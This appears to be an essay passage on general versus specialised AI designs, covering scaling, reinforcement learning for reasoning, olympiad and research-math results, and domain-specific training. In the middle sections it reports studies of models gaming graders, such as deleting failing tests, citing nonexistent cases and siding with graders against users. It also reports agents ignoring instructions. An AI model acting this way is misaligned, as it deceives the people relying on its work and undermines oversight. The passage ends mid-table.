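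Performance on a task can also change much faster than the loss. Suppose a calculation takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes correctly about 8 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds about 61 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, about 95 per cent.

A forecaster who knew Hoffmann's formula could have predicted GPT-3's average loss quite well without knowing which arithmetic problems it would be able to solve. Brown and colleagues found that a version with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time, while the full version got nearly all of them right. By the formula, the two models' losses should differ by only about 4 per cent. The full version still solved only about 9 per cent of five-digit additions.

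### Learning to reason at length

People usually publish their answers without most of the working, so a network that imitates published text gets limited practice at solving hard problems. AI companies therefore add reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one such method with its R1 model in 2025:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, each with its working.
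2. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The method subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, they each get about +1.73 and the others get about −0.58.
4. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

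Attempts that include checking a result or trying a second approach succeed more often, so the model learns to do these things more, even without examples. AlphaZero also improved by learning from results. Both methods work best where a computer can easily check the result, as it can in programming and much of mathematics but rarely in contract law.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models (2025)* shows how much this training can improve performance. It rates models on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. GPT-4o, which had no training in long reasoning, got a rating of 808, ahead of 11 per cent of competitors. OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, reached 1673, ahead of 89 per cent.

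### Hand-designed strategies in programming contests

OpenAI also built a specialised version, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The company trained o1 further on hard programming problems and taught it the contest's submission format. Engineers then designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit:

1. Divide each problem into the subtasks that judges score separately, and generate 10,000 programs for each.
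2. Run the programs on 256 test inputs that the model has helped to create, and group together those whose outputs all match.
3. Rank the groups using a learned measure of quality and penalties for failing tests, with settings tuned on problems from earlier olympiads.
4. Submit up to 50 programs, starting with the hardest subtasks, and use solved subtasks to eliminate candidates for larger ones.

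OpenAI's later model o3 had no such procedure. It received each problem whole and produced 1,024 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. o3 often wrote a second program, slower but simpler, and compared its outputs with those of the first. It learned to do this in training, whereas engineers had built a more elaborate form of checking into o1-ioi.

| System on Codeforces | Rating |
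|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with extra programming training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, with the full hand-designed strategy | 2214 |
| o3, without a hand-designed strategy | 2724 |

The specialised work added 541 points to o1's rating, more than half of them from rejecting programs that failed the public tests. But o3 was rated another 510 points above the specialised system, o1-ioi. Under the usual rating formula, a competitor with that lead would beat it in about 95 per cent of contests.

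The olympiad results were similar. In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points and finished near the middle of the field. Choosing 50 of its programs at random would have scored about 156, so its selection strategy added about 57 points. When OpenAI later allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem and used no selection strategy, it scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It could write many of the right programs but could not reliably select them. o3 scored 396 with only 50 submissions.

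We can't attribute the whole difference to generality. OpenAI gave o3 more reinforcement learning. It tested o3 after the contest, using a later version with more recent training data, though it checked that the problems were not in that data. OpenAI does not report a test of o3 with the hand-designed strategy, which might have raised its score. A newer general model beat an older specialised one, but the comparison between o1 and o1-ioi shows that specialisation still helped when the models were of the same generation.

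OpenAI also gave its general models, o1 and o3, some help that suited programming. It gave them a tool for running code and trained them on problems whose answers a program could check. But such a tool is useful in many domains, and o3's better reasoning also helped outside programming contests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, o3 beat o1 by 22.8 percentage points without any specialised strategy.

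Engineering can still make up for a weaker model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) generated large numbers of programs with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, then grouped and ranked them by a method much like o1-ioi's. This was enough for a gold medal at the 2025 olympiad, the first for an open-weight model. As with KataGo, people who can't use the strongest general system have more to gain from specialised work.

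### The mathematics olympiads of 2024 and 2025

DeepMind used two specialised systems on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's method of search and learning, and wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry, using a language model and a hand-built deduction engine. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

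A year later, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold, according to Cumhuriyet's *Deneysel bir OpenAI modeli matematik olimpiyatlarında altın madalya kazandı*. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language and had the same nine hours as the students. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the three-person team says it used general-purpose reinforcement learning, including on tasks whose results are hard to check, instead of formal proof tools. Google's general model, Gemini Deep Think, got the same score, but with some domain-specific tuning. Google had given it a selection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general advice on olympiad problems.

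The general models did better in less time and without anyone translating the problems. But they were a year newer, they were tested on different problems, and OpenAI did not disclose how much computing power its model used. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, a specialised system from 2025 that also wrote proofs in Lean, is a fairer comparison. It scored 30 points on the 2025 problems in three days, and later solved five of the six with more searching. The general models were still ahead, but by much less than the comparison with 2024 suggests. A computer could also check Seed-Prover's proofs, whereas the general models' proofs, written in ordinary language, needed expert graders.

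### Research mathematics in 2026

In the Sequoia interview, OpenAI's team still saw a large gap between winning an olympiad and making a research breakthrough. General models crossed it within a year. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company described it as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or given a system for searching through proof strategies. The proof used ideas from algebraic number theory, which is far from the elementary geometry of the question.

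An unreleased model could still have had advantages unknown to outsiders. But Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports a later study in which another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reproduced the result on its own in eight attempts. That makes it less likely that the first proof depended on special preparation.

Writing the prompt can still take some work. After OpenAI released the prompt behind one successful proof, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of it was meant to get the model to put in enough effort. Such encouragement is human help, but little of it has to be specific to one branch of mathematics.

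#### Navier–Stokes

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. They proved that the speed of a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can grow without limit in a finite time, even if the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the method. About 10,000 copies of an internal model worked together as agents that could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

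People made several decisions during the work. They started because of a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also switched to a better-trained version of the model and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to share the most useful ideas between groups.

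OpenAI describes the system as an internal model, but not as general-purpose. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the same model produced results in algebra, topology and logic, so it was not a specialist in fluids. The tools and groups of agents would also suit other problems. However, people had to choose what to tell the agents about this particular problem, and the scale was unusual. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) calculates that the tokens for the whole effort would have cost about $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.

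The agents also relied on recent human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined infinitely many smooth layers to build solutions that break down. The outside force in their version did not stay smooth, and the agents found a way to keep it smooth.

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI says its staff and agents didn't see that work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. If such data did help, the model may have learned something specific to the problem without anyone intending it. The model would then have had more relevant information than the prompts suggest, though its architecture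 would be no less general.

#### Matrix multiplication

OpenAI's October release is better evidence of breadth, because the company used one method for many problems. It gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all of them came from one agent answering one prompt, and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* names some exceptions, including work on the Riemann zeta function. The model solved problems in many fields with little human help for each, but the release contained fewer than one group of results for every ten problems the model tried.

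One of these results was about multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The usual way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n³ arithmetic operations. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be matrices, so we can divide a large matrix into four blocks, divide each block into four, and so on. This method takes about n^(log₂ 7), or n^2.81, operations.

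More generally, if r multiplications of blocks are enough to multiply two v × v matrices of blocks, the exponent is log_v r. For example, a method that multiplied two 16 × 16 matrices of blocks with 512 multiplications instead of the usual 4,096 would have an exponent of exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Decades of work had lowered the best exponent to about 2.37 before OpenAI's model proved that 9/4 was possible.

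The model started with identities for multiplying polynomials and used an abstract theory of Strassen's to show that fast methods must exist, without finding a table of multiplications like his. Mathematicians soon rebuilt the argument. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) replaces part of the abstract theory with a simpler tool, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) constructs explicit identities whose exponents come as close to 9/4 as desired.

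DeepMind had built a specialised system for this subject, AlphaTensor, in 2022. It adapted AlphaZero to treat the search for multiplication identities as a game, and found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, which gives an exponent of about 2.78. The comparison with the later model isn't entirely fair, because AlphaTensor searched for small practical methods and had far less computing power. But its design limited it to finding such identities, while the later model could use a different kind of proof.

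In November, OpenAI published a proof that no method of matrix multiplication can have an exponent below 9/4, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. The proof shows that if matrix multiplication were any faster, checking a list for repeated items would be easier than another result allows. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed, while reading the proof, that it also contained a lower bound on the size of circuits for this check, a kind of bound researchers had sought since the early 1970s.

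NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* attributes the November proof to an unnamed OpenAI model and doesn't describe any special set-up. A post quoted in HeadTopics' *OpenAIが57年来の数学の難問「行列乗算はどこまで効率化できるのか」に決着をつける論文を公開* (2026) says the model had been working on the lower bound since the October release. We therefore shouldn't assume the proof took only the three hours of computing typical of October's results.

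#### Breadth of the evidence

Together, the mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence that general models can do original work without a separate architecture for each branch of mathematics. They are weaker evidence about car design or law, because mathematicians state their problems precisely, have written down centuries of relevant knowledge, and can often check answers by computer. Because all 372 groups of results share these advantages, they aren't 372 independent tests of generality.

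### Do scores rise together because of general ability?

Researchers also look for generality by comparing scores on many tests at once. The research group Epoch AI combines them in its Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)*. The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and expects the model's score to be

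1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

Suppose s is 1 for two benchmarks, with difficulties of 0 and 3. A model with capability 1 should score about 73 per cent on the easier benchmark and 12 per cent on the harder one. A model with capability 3 should score about 95 and 50 per cent. Once enough models have been tested on both benchmarks, Epoch can compare a model tested only on the easier one with a model tested only on the harder one. The method doesn't use release dates or computing power, but the estimated capability of new models rises roughly in a straight line over time.

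The index is useful for measuring progress, but it assumes a single scale of capability, so it can't establish that there is one. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at law might get the same C as one that is decent at both. Someone choosing a model for legal work would need the separate scores.

Other researchers have tested how many scales are necessary. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan and colleagues found that three underlying dimensions explained about 97 per cent of the variation in common benchmark scores, and the first explained most of it. Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), compared 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, fitted the results better than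 a single general ability. Scores were closely related in both studies, but the studies differ on how well one number summarises a model's abilities.

A strong common factor can arise without a shared skill. Suppose a company sells a law program and a chemistry program that share no parts, and uses more computing power on both every year. Their scores will rise together, and across several years the correlation could be almost perfect, even though learning chemistry has never helped the law program.

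We can check for this by comparing models that used the same amount of computing power. Suppose law and chemistry scores each have a correlation of 0.95 with the logarithm of computing power, and a correlation of r with each other. The correlation that remains after accounting for computing power is

(r − 0.95²) / (1 − 0.95²).

If r is 0.90, the result is about −0.03, so scale explains the whole relationship. If r is 0.96, the result is about 0.59, so the two scores share something besides scale. A small difference in r can therefore change the interpretation. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each family of models, the main dimension of ability rose steadily with the logarithm of computing power, so scale must account for much of the common factor.

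If more computing power improves one design at both law and chemistry, and engineers do no separate work for either, then the design is general even if learning one subject doesn't help with the other. Transfer between subjects would be a further advantage, because a model could use what it learned in a domain with plenty of data to improve in one with little.

Testing transfer directly requires training a model in one domain and measuring it in others. Huan and colleagues did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), training copies of one model on mathematics problems alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other domains, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse in them. So transfer can occur, but it depends on the training method as well as the architecture. Benchmark correlations can't show this, and they would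 look much the same if developers had collected extra training data for every tested subject.

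## How much domain-specific work remains inside general models?

A company can improve its language model at contract law without changing the transformer architecture. It can add legal text to the training data, pay lawyers to write example answers, and build a simulated law office for the model to practise in. This tuning is as domain-specific as AlphaGo's hand-made Go features were. Critics therefore object that engineers have only moved their work from the architecture to the data and training. If they are right, a model that can handle law, chemistry and accounting may be a collection of separately taught skills that share a network.

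### Where people put the work

Developers make their first choices about subject matter when they mix the training text. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia about 3.4 times over but on less than half of a much larger web crawl, so each Wikipedia token counted nearly eight times as much as a token from the crawl. They favored Wikipedia mostly for the quality of its writing. Meta chose the mix for its 2024 Llama 3 models more by subject. About 50 per cent of the tokens covered general knowledge, 25 per cent mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent computer code, and 8 per cent languages other than English. People do not devote a quarter of their writing to mathematics and reasoning, so some of the models' mathematical skill comes from Meta's decision to emphasize the subject.

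Setting the shares need not take much human work, however. In *DoReMi* (2023), Xie and colleagues trained a small network, repeatedly giving more weight to the kinds of text it still had most to learn from. They then used the resulting shares to train a network about 30 times larger. It matched the accuracy of a network trained on the usual shares after about 38 per cent as many steps, although the method had no information about the tests. A procedure like this works for any subject and belongs with the general design. It does not supply good text about a neglected subject, which somebody may have to write.

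The cost of expert-written examples is easier to estimate. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to write prompts and build financial models for training. If 100 of them worked 20 hours a week, OpenAI would pay them $300,000 a week to help train its models for one kind of office work.

A reinforcement-learning environment costs more to build than a set of examples. It consists of tasks, software in which the model can act, and a grader that turns the result into a reward. For contract law, the builders might need a folder of past agreements, a simulated client whose instructions change, and a way to tell good drafts from bad ones. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The figure was a possible budget,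 not actual spending, but it suggests the company thought much work remained.

The grader is often the hardest part to build, because no short program can grade a contract. Scale Labs' *Papers* lists a *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* for law and finance from November 2025. The data company Scale recruited 182 qualified professionals, who produced 1,100 tasks with 19,356 grading criteria, about 18 per task. The benchmark is a test, not a training set, but a company that wanted to reward good legal work in training would need similar criteria.

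A model may also find ways to satisfy a grader without doing the task. The security company Gray Swan gave models 25 scenarios in which they could cheat like this. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so 4.1 per cent of the time, while models from several other companies cheated more than 10 per cent of the time. The shortcuts differ by domain. A model writing code can delete a failing test, and a model writing a legal brief can cite a case that doesn't exist. So whoever builds an environment has to know the domain well enough to guess how a model might cheat in it.

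People can also add tools and instructions when they use a model. A law firm can give a general model access to its files and a page about house style in an afternoon, without training the model. This kind of tuning takes the least effort and is the easiest to overlook when a company reports a result.

### Training in one domain and testing in another

Researchers can test whether a model has one general ability or many separate ones by leaving a domain out of its training. Suppose a model scores 40 on a law test. Researchers train one copy on every domain except law, and another on all of them. If the first copy then scores 55 and the second 60, the first achieved three quarters of the second's improvement without any training on law. If the skills were separate, the first copy would stay near 40.

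Huan and colleagues ran a more extreme version of this test, using only mathematics. They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, and used the same problems for both methods. For imitation, a larger model generated the solutions, and the researchers discarded those that ended in a wrong answer.

| Test | Before training | Reinforcement | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
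| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

The copy trained by imitation still improved at science and planning, but it became much worse at following instructions and spotting invented facts. Huan and colleagues found the same advantage for reinforcement learning when they compared more than 20 models that other groups had released, though those models also differed in size, data and design.

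The paper's summary measure probably overstates the transfer. It averages the percentage gains over the starting model within each group of tests, then divides the average outside mathematics by the average in mathematics. The published scores on the four tests of science, programming, medicine and planning give about 84 per cent for reinforcement, although the paper prints 79.6. Most of this comes from the planning test, where the score rose sixfold. The starting model may have done so badly there partly because it had not learned to give answers in the required form, since copies trained in quite different ways all jumped to between 65 and 70. Without the planning test, the figure falls to about 15 per cent for reinforcement and roughly zero for imitation.

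A transfer of 15 per cent is still useful when nobody has done any work on the other domains. Reinforcement mainly changed the model's use of words such as "But" and "So", which connect the steps of an argument, while imitation also changed many words unrelated to the task. The model may therefore have carried over a habit of stopping to reconsider, which could help with a program or a diagnosis as well as with an equation.

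The researchers also suggest that reinforcement did less damage because it disturbed the network's internal activity less. Their measurements on mathematics fit this explanation, with an average shift of 8.5 for reinforcement and 19.2 for imitation. The results on tests that need little reasoning fit it less well, because reinforcement had an average score of 53.2 and imitation 21.1, even though their shifts were almost the same, at 36.9 and 38.2.

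A larger difficulty is that Qwen's earlier training had already covered medicine and programming. Huan and colleagues excluded these domains only from the last stage of training, so the copy may have become better at using what it had already learned. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that correct rewards raised an earlier Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 29.1 points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4. The random rewards contained no information about mathematics, so most of the ability behind these gains must already have been in the model. Other model families did not improve in this way, so it is risky to generalize from experiments on Qwen alone.

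Cheng and colleagues studied more training domains in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). They assembled 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation and tables, and compared training within a domain with training outside it. Models improved easily at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on other domains, but needed training in the domain itself to improve much at logic puzzles, simulation or tables. The researchers attribute this difference to the text used early in training, where the first three subjects are common and the other three are rare.

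If that is correct, a model needs less special training in subjects that people have written a lot about. The car company's model has been trained on plenty of physics and engineering text, but hardly anyone publishes the raw output of crash simulations, so the company would probably have to provide that training itself. Cheng and colleagues also had to do domain-specific work, because each of their six domains needed its own rewards and its own filtering of bad problems.

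### What varied training might produce

Training on a large enough variety of environments might teach a model more than a separate skill for each one. In any environment, a model can raise its score with a trick that works only there or with a general strategy that works everywhere. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that variety favours general strategies.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each round of training raises the weight of any helpful strategy by 2 per cent, and a general strategy starts with a millionth of the weight of each local trick. After 1,000 rounds in one environment, both have grown about 400 million times, so the local trick is still a million times stronger. Now spread the same 1,000 rounds over 100 environments. Each local trick gets ten rounds and grows by only 22 per cent. The general strategy helps in every round, so it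 still grows 400 million times and ends up more than 300 times stronger than any of the tricks. (The calculation ignores the fact that training can reinforce only what a model tries, and a strategy this rare would hardly ever come up.)

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) replaces such toy models with a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, at the same computing power, favours strategies that work across environments. A company that built a thousand narrow environments could then end up with a general strategy that nobody had set out to teach. An experiment could test this by increasing the number of training domains while keeping computing power fixed, then checking whether scores in a held-out domain rise.

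However, a strategy that works in every environment may still be of little use outside them. Both works are mainly about reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and supplies it. Such a model would do well wherever there was a grader, so its scores would rise together across many subjects. But a law firm could learn little from those scores about how the model would behave with a client if nobody was going to grade the work.

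The evidence that reinforcement learning makes models side with their grader is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions sided with the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

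### How uneven general models are

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls current models jagged because they match experts on many demanding tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. If training produced one general ability, we might instead expect a model to be about equally good at tasks that people find equally hard.

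OpenAI has measured this among its own researchers. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, the company estimates how often its agents complete an assigned task without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The results by type of work, two of which come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), vary much more:

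| Type of work | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

These five rates average 48 per cent. If a project needs one task of each type, and success at one doesn't affect the others, the chance that the agents finish all five without help is 0.79 × 0.72 × 0.35 × 0.29 × 0.25, or about 1.4 per cent. That chance matters much more than the average to a company that wants to run the project without people, though a company willing to have people step in could still save a lot of time.

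An average can also rise without any single ability improving. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving tasks, the overall rate would be 52 per cent. If they learned from experience and made four fifths of the tasks monitoring, the same agents would reach 68 per cent. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, which could explain part of the rise since March.

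The length of task an agent can handle also depends on the required success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that, for agents to succeed 80 per cent of the time, tasks can last at most about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. The essay argues against forecasts of very fast progress, and its adjustment is a matter of judgement. But even if its conclusions about the future are wrong, an agent that finishes half of its three-hour tasks may be reliable only on much shorter ones.

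Some of this unevenness depends on which domains have good graders. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a trial of work that no program can grade. Researchers at Princeton and their colleagues took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but abandoned them after tests on poor data, and they finished with more than half of one budget unspent. They also ignored explicit instructions about how to divide their time, so a page of instructions is easy to write but doesn't always work. The trial covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

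*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a test from Google with 544 questions that are easy for people to answer and easy to mark, so a shortage of graders does not explain models' failures on it. One question shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, so the researchers could check whether a model that solved one variant also solved the others.

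The five best of 18 models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and across a family, they averaged 85.8 per cent, and the best reached 92.4. Some drop is expected, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right about 89 per cent of the time. Some of the smaller models did far worse. For one of the 18, the share of families it could solve at its best was 80 percentage points higher than the share it solved consistently.

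Kelly and colleagues chose their questions to expose failures. For each original question, at least one of five models had to fail at least once in four attempts, and the question had to make the failure look absurd. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail at ordinary simple questions, which is presumably less often. They are better evidence of where failures occur. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text.

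This casts some doubt on the idea that one design learns everything equally well from enough practice. A company could generate millions of pictures of mugs and count the mugs automatically, so labelled examples are easy to get. The transformer may be poorly suited to this kind of seeing, or developers may have spent less effort on it. The exam can't show which explanation is right. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says that leading models made significant progress on the questions over six months, but it doesn't say whether anyone trained them specifically for such tasks.

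### Is this the content Hanson had in mind?

Hanson expected the abilities of future machines to come mainly from ["vast mental content and computational resources"], and paying for bankers, lawyers and simulated offices looks a lot like paying for content. On this reading, language models got the easy part of human knowledge from the internet, and companies are now paying for the rest, one kind of work at a time. The results of Cheng and colleagues fit this reading well, since models needed special practice specifically in domains where the internet had little relevant material.

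Defenders of general architectures can reply that this work achieves a lot for the effort it takes. Lenat's staff had to write what they knew in a logical notation, fact by fact, whereas a banker only has to do her job and explain which answers are good. The same training method then works on her examples and on a chemist's. The company can also reuse these examples, and it can usually train next year's model in an environment built for this year's, so it need not repeat all the work of entering a domain.

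It is odd to count reuse against Hanson, though, because he predicted something close to it. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that even AIs with the same architecture would find it fairly hard to share learned knowledge. Hanson thought that designs would become more standard, which would make sharing easy. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges Hanson the clear winner on this question, since most developers now use transformers and routinely build on each other's trained networks.

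The defenders also claim that AI increasingly does the work itself. That is true of research at OpenAI as a whole, where agents' success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) adds that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. Agents also help to build environments, but this is among their weakest tasks, with a success rate of 29 per cent. And people still mostly decide what the models should learn. The staff who work on the later stages of training, where most such environments are used, credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

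Whether any of this is cheap depends on the cost per domain, which developers rarely publish. If $1 billion of environments covered 1,000 kinds of work, each would cost $1 million, less than many companies would pay for a specialised system of their own. If it covered ten, each would cost $100 million, and it would be hard to call the result general. Whether the cost per domain falls as domains are added matters even more than its current level. A general learner should need fewer hours of human help with its thousandth domain than with its tenth, because more of what it needs will carry over from earlier ones. If the hours stay the same, each new domain still needs as much engineering as the last, even though they all share one network.

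## When does built-in domain knowledge still beat a general design?

A company that pays for domain-specific work needs to know how long its advantage will last. The best-known argument that it won't last is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods win by a large margin in the long run because they can use more computing power.

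### Sutton's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so a project that runs slightly longer than usual will end up with far more of it.
2. Search and learning, the two main general methods, keep improving as computation grows.
3. Knowledge that people build into a system helps at first, but the gains level off, and the added complexity makes it harder to use more computation.
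4. Time that researchers spend on building in knowledge is time they don't spend on general methods.

Sutton supports them with four cases. In 1997, a chess computer that relied on deep search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of chess. Computer Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-made detectors for edges and other features.

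These cases support the first two premises well. But Sutton chose fields in which general methods had already won, so his examples can't show how often the third premise holds. The vision case also fits his advice badly. He lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in, yet he grants that modern vision networks use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". Convolution is a built-in symmetry, since it applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image.

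The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied six days later, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that a network would cost many times more to train if it had to learn that objects can appear anywhere. He thought vision networks needed more built-in knowledge. People see a stop sign as red in almost any light, but one network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign.

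Brooks also argued that human work had moved to collecting and labelling huge data sets and designing a suitable network for each problem. He wanted to count the total cost of a solution, including electricity. The computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20. He added that improvements in chips were slowing.

Total cost is the right basis for comparing the two approaches, but it doesn't always favour built-in knowledge, because a labelled data set can train any number of later networks, while a hand-built colour detector may suit only one. Slower progress in chips would mean general methods took longer to win, but they would still win. Brooks's point about convolution is harder to answer, because convolution is built-in knowledge that helped for many years.

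In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether language models fit Sutton's bitter lesson. Sutton said that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the human-knowledge approach losing. Patel asked why a developer could not start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton said that this was not wrong in principle, but that in practice people had always become locked into the human-knowledge approach.

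On this view, a language model has a general architecture but a lot of human content, which is close to how Hanson would describe it. The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute Sutton, because he had already distinguished mathematics, which works out the consequences of assumptions, from the physical world, whose behavior a system has to learn. But he gave no date by which experience should win, so it is hard to say what would count against him. The third premise is easier to test, because researchers can measure how each kind of design's error falls as data or computation grows.

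### Constant and growing advantages

Built-in knowledge can lower the whole error curve by a constant factor or make the curve steeper.

Suppose a general design's reducible error, which is the part that more data can remove, falls as D^−0.1, where D is the amount of data. (This has the same form as the data term in the scaling formula for language models.) We can choose units so that both D and the error start at 1. A specialised design that cuts this error by 20 per cent at every scale has an error of 0.8 × D^−0.1. To match it, the general design needs k times as much data, where

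k^−0.1 = 0.8, so k = 0.8^−10, or about 9.3.

The figure is the same whether the company starts with a thousand examples or a billion.

Now suppose another specialised design starts with the same error as the general one, but its error falls as D^−0.12. The general design then needs D^0.2 times as much data to match it, so the specialised design's advantage grows with D.

| Data, relative to the start | Constant gain: error cut | Extra data it is worth | Steeper slope: error cut | Extra data it is worth |
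|---|---|---|---|---|
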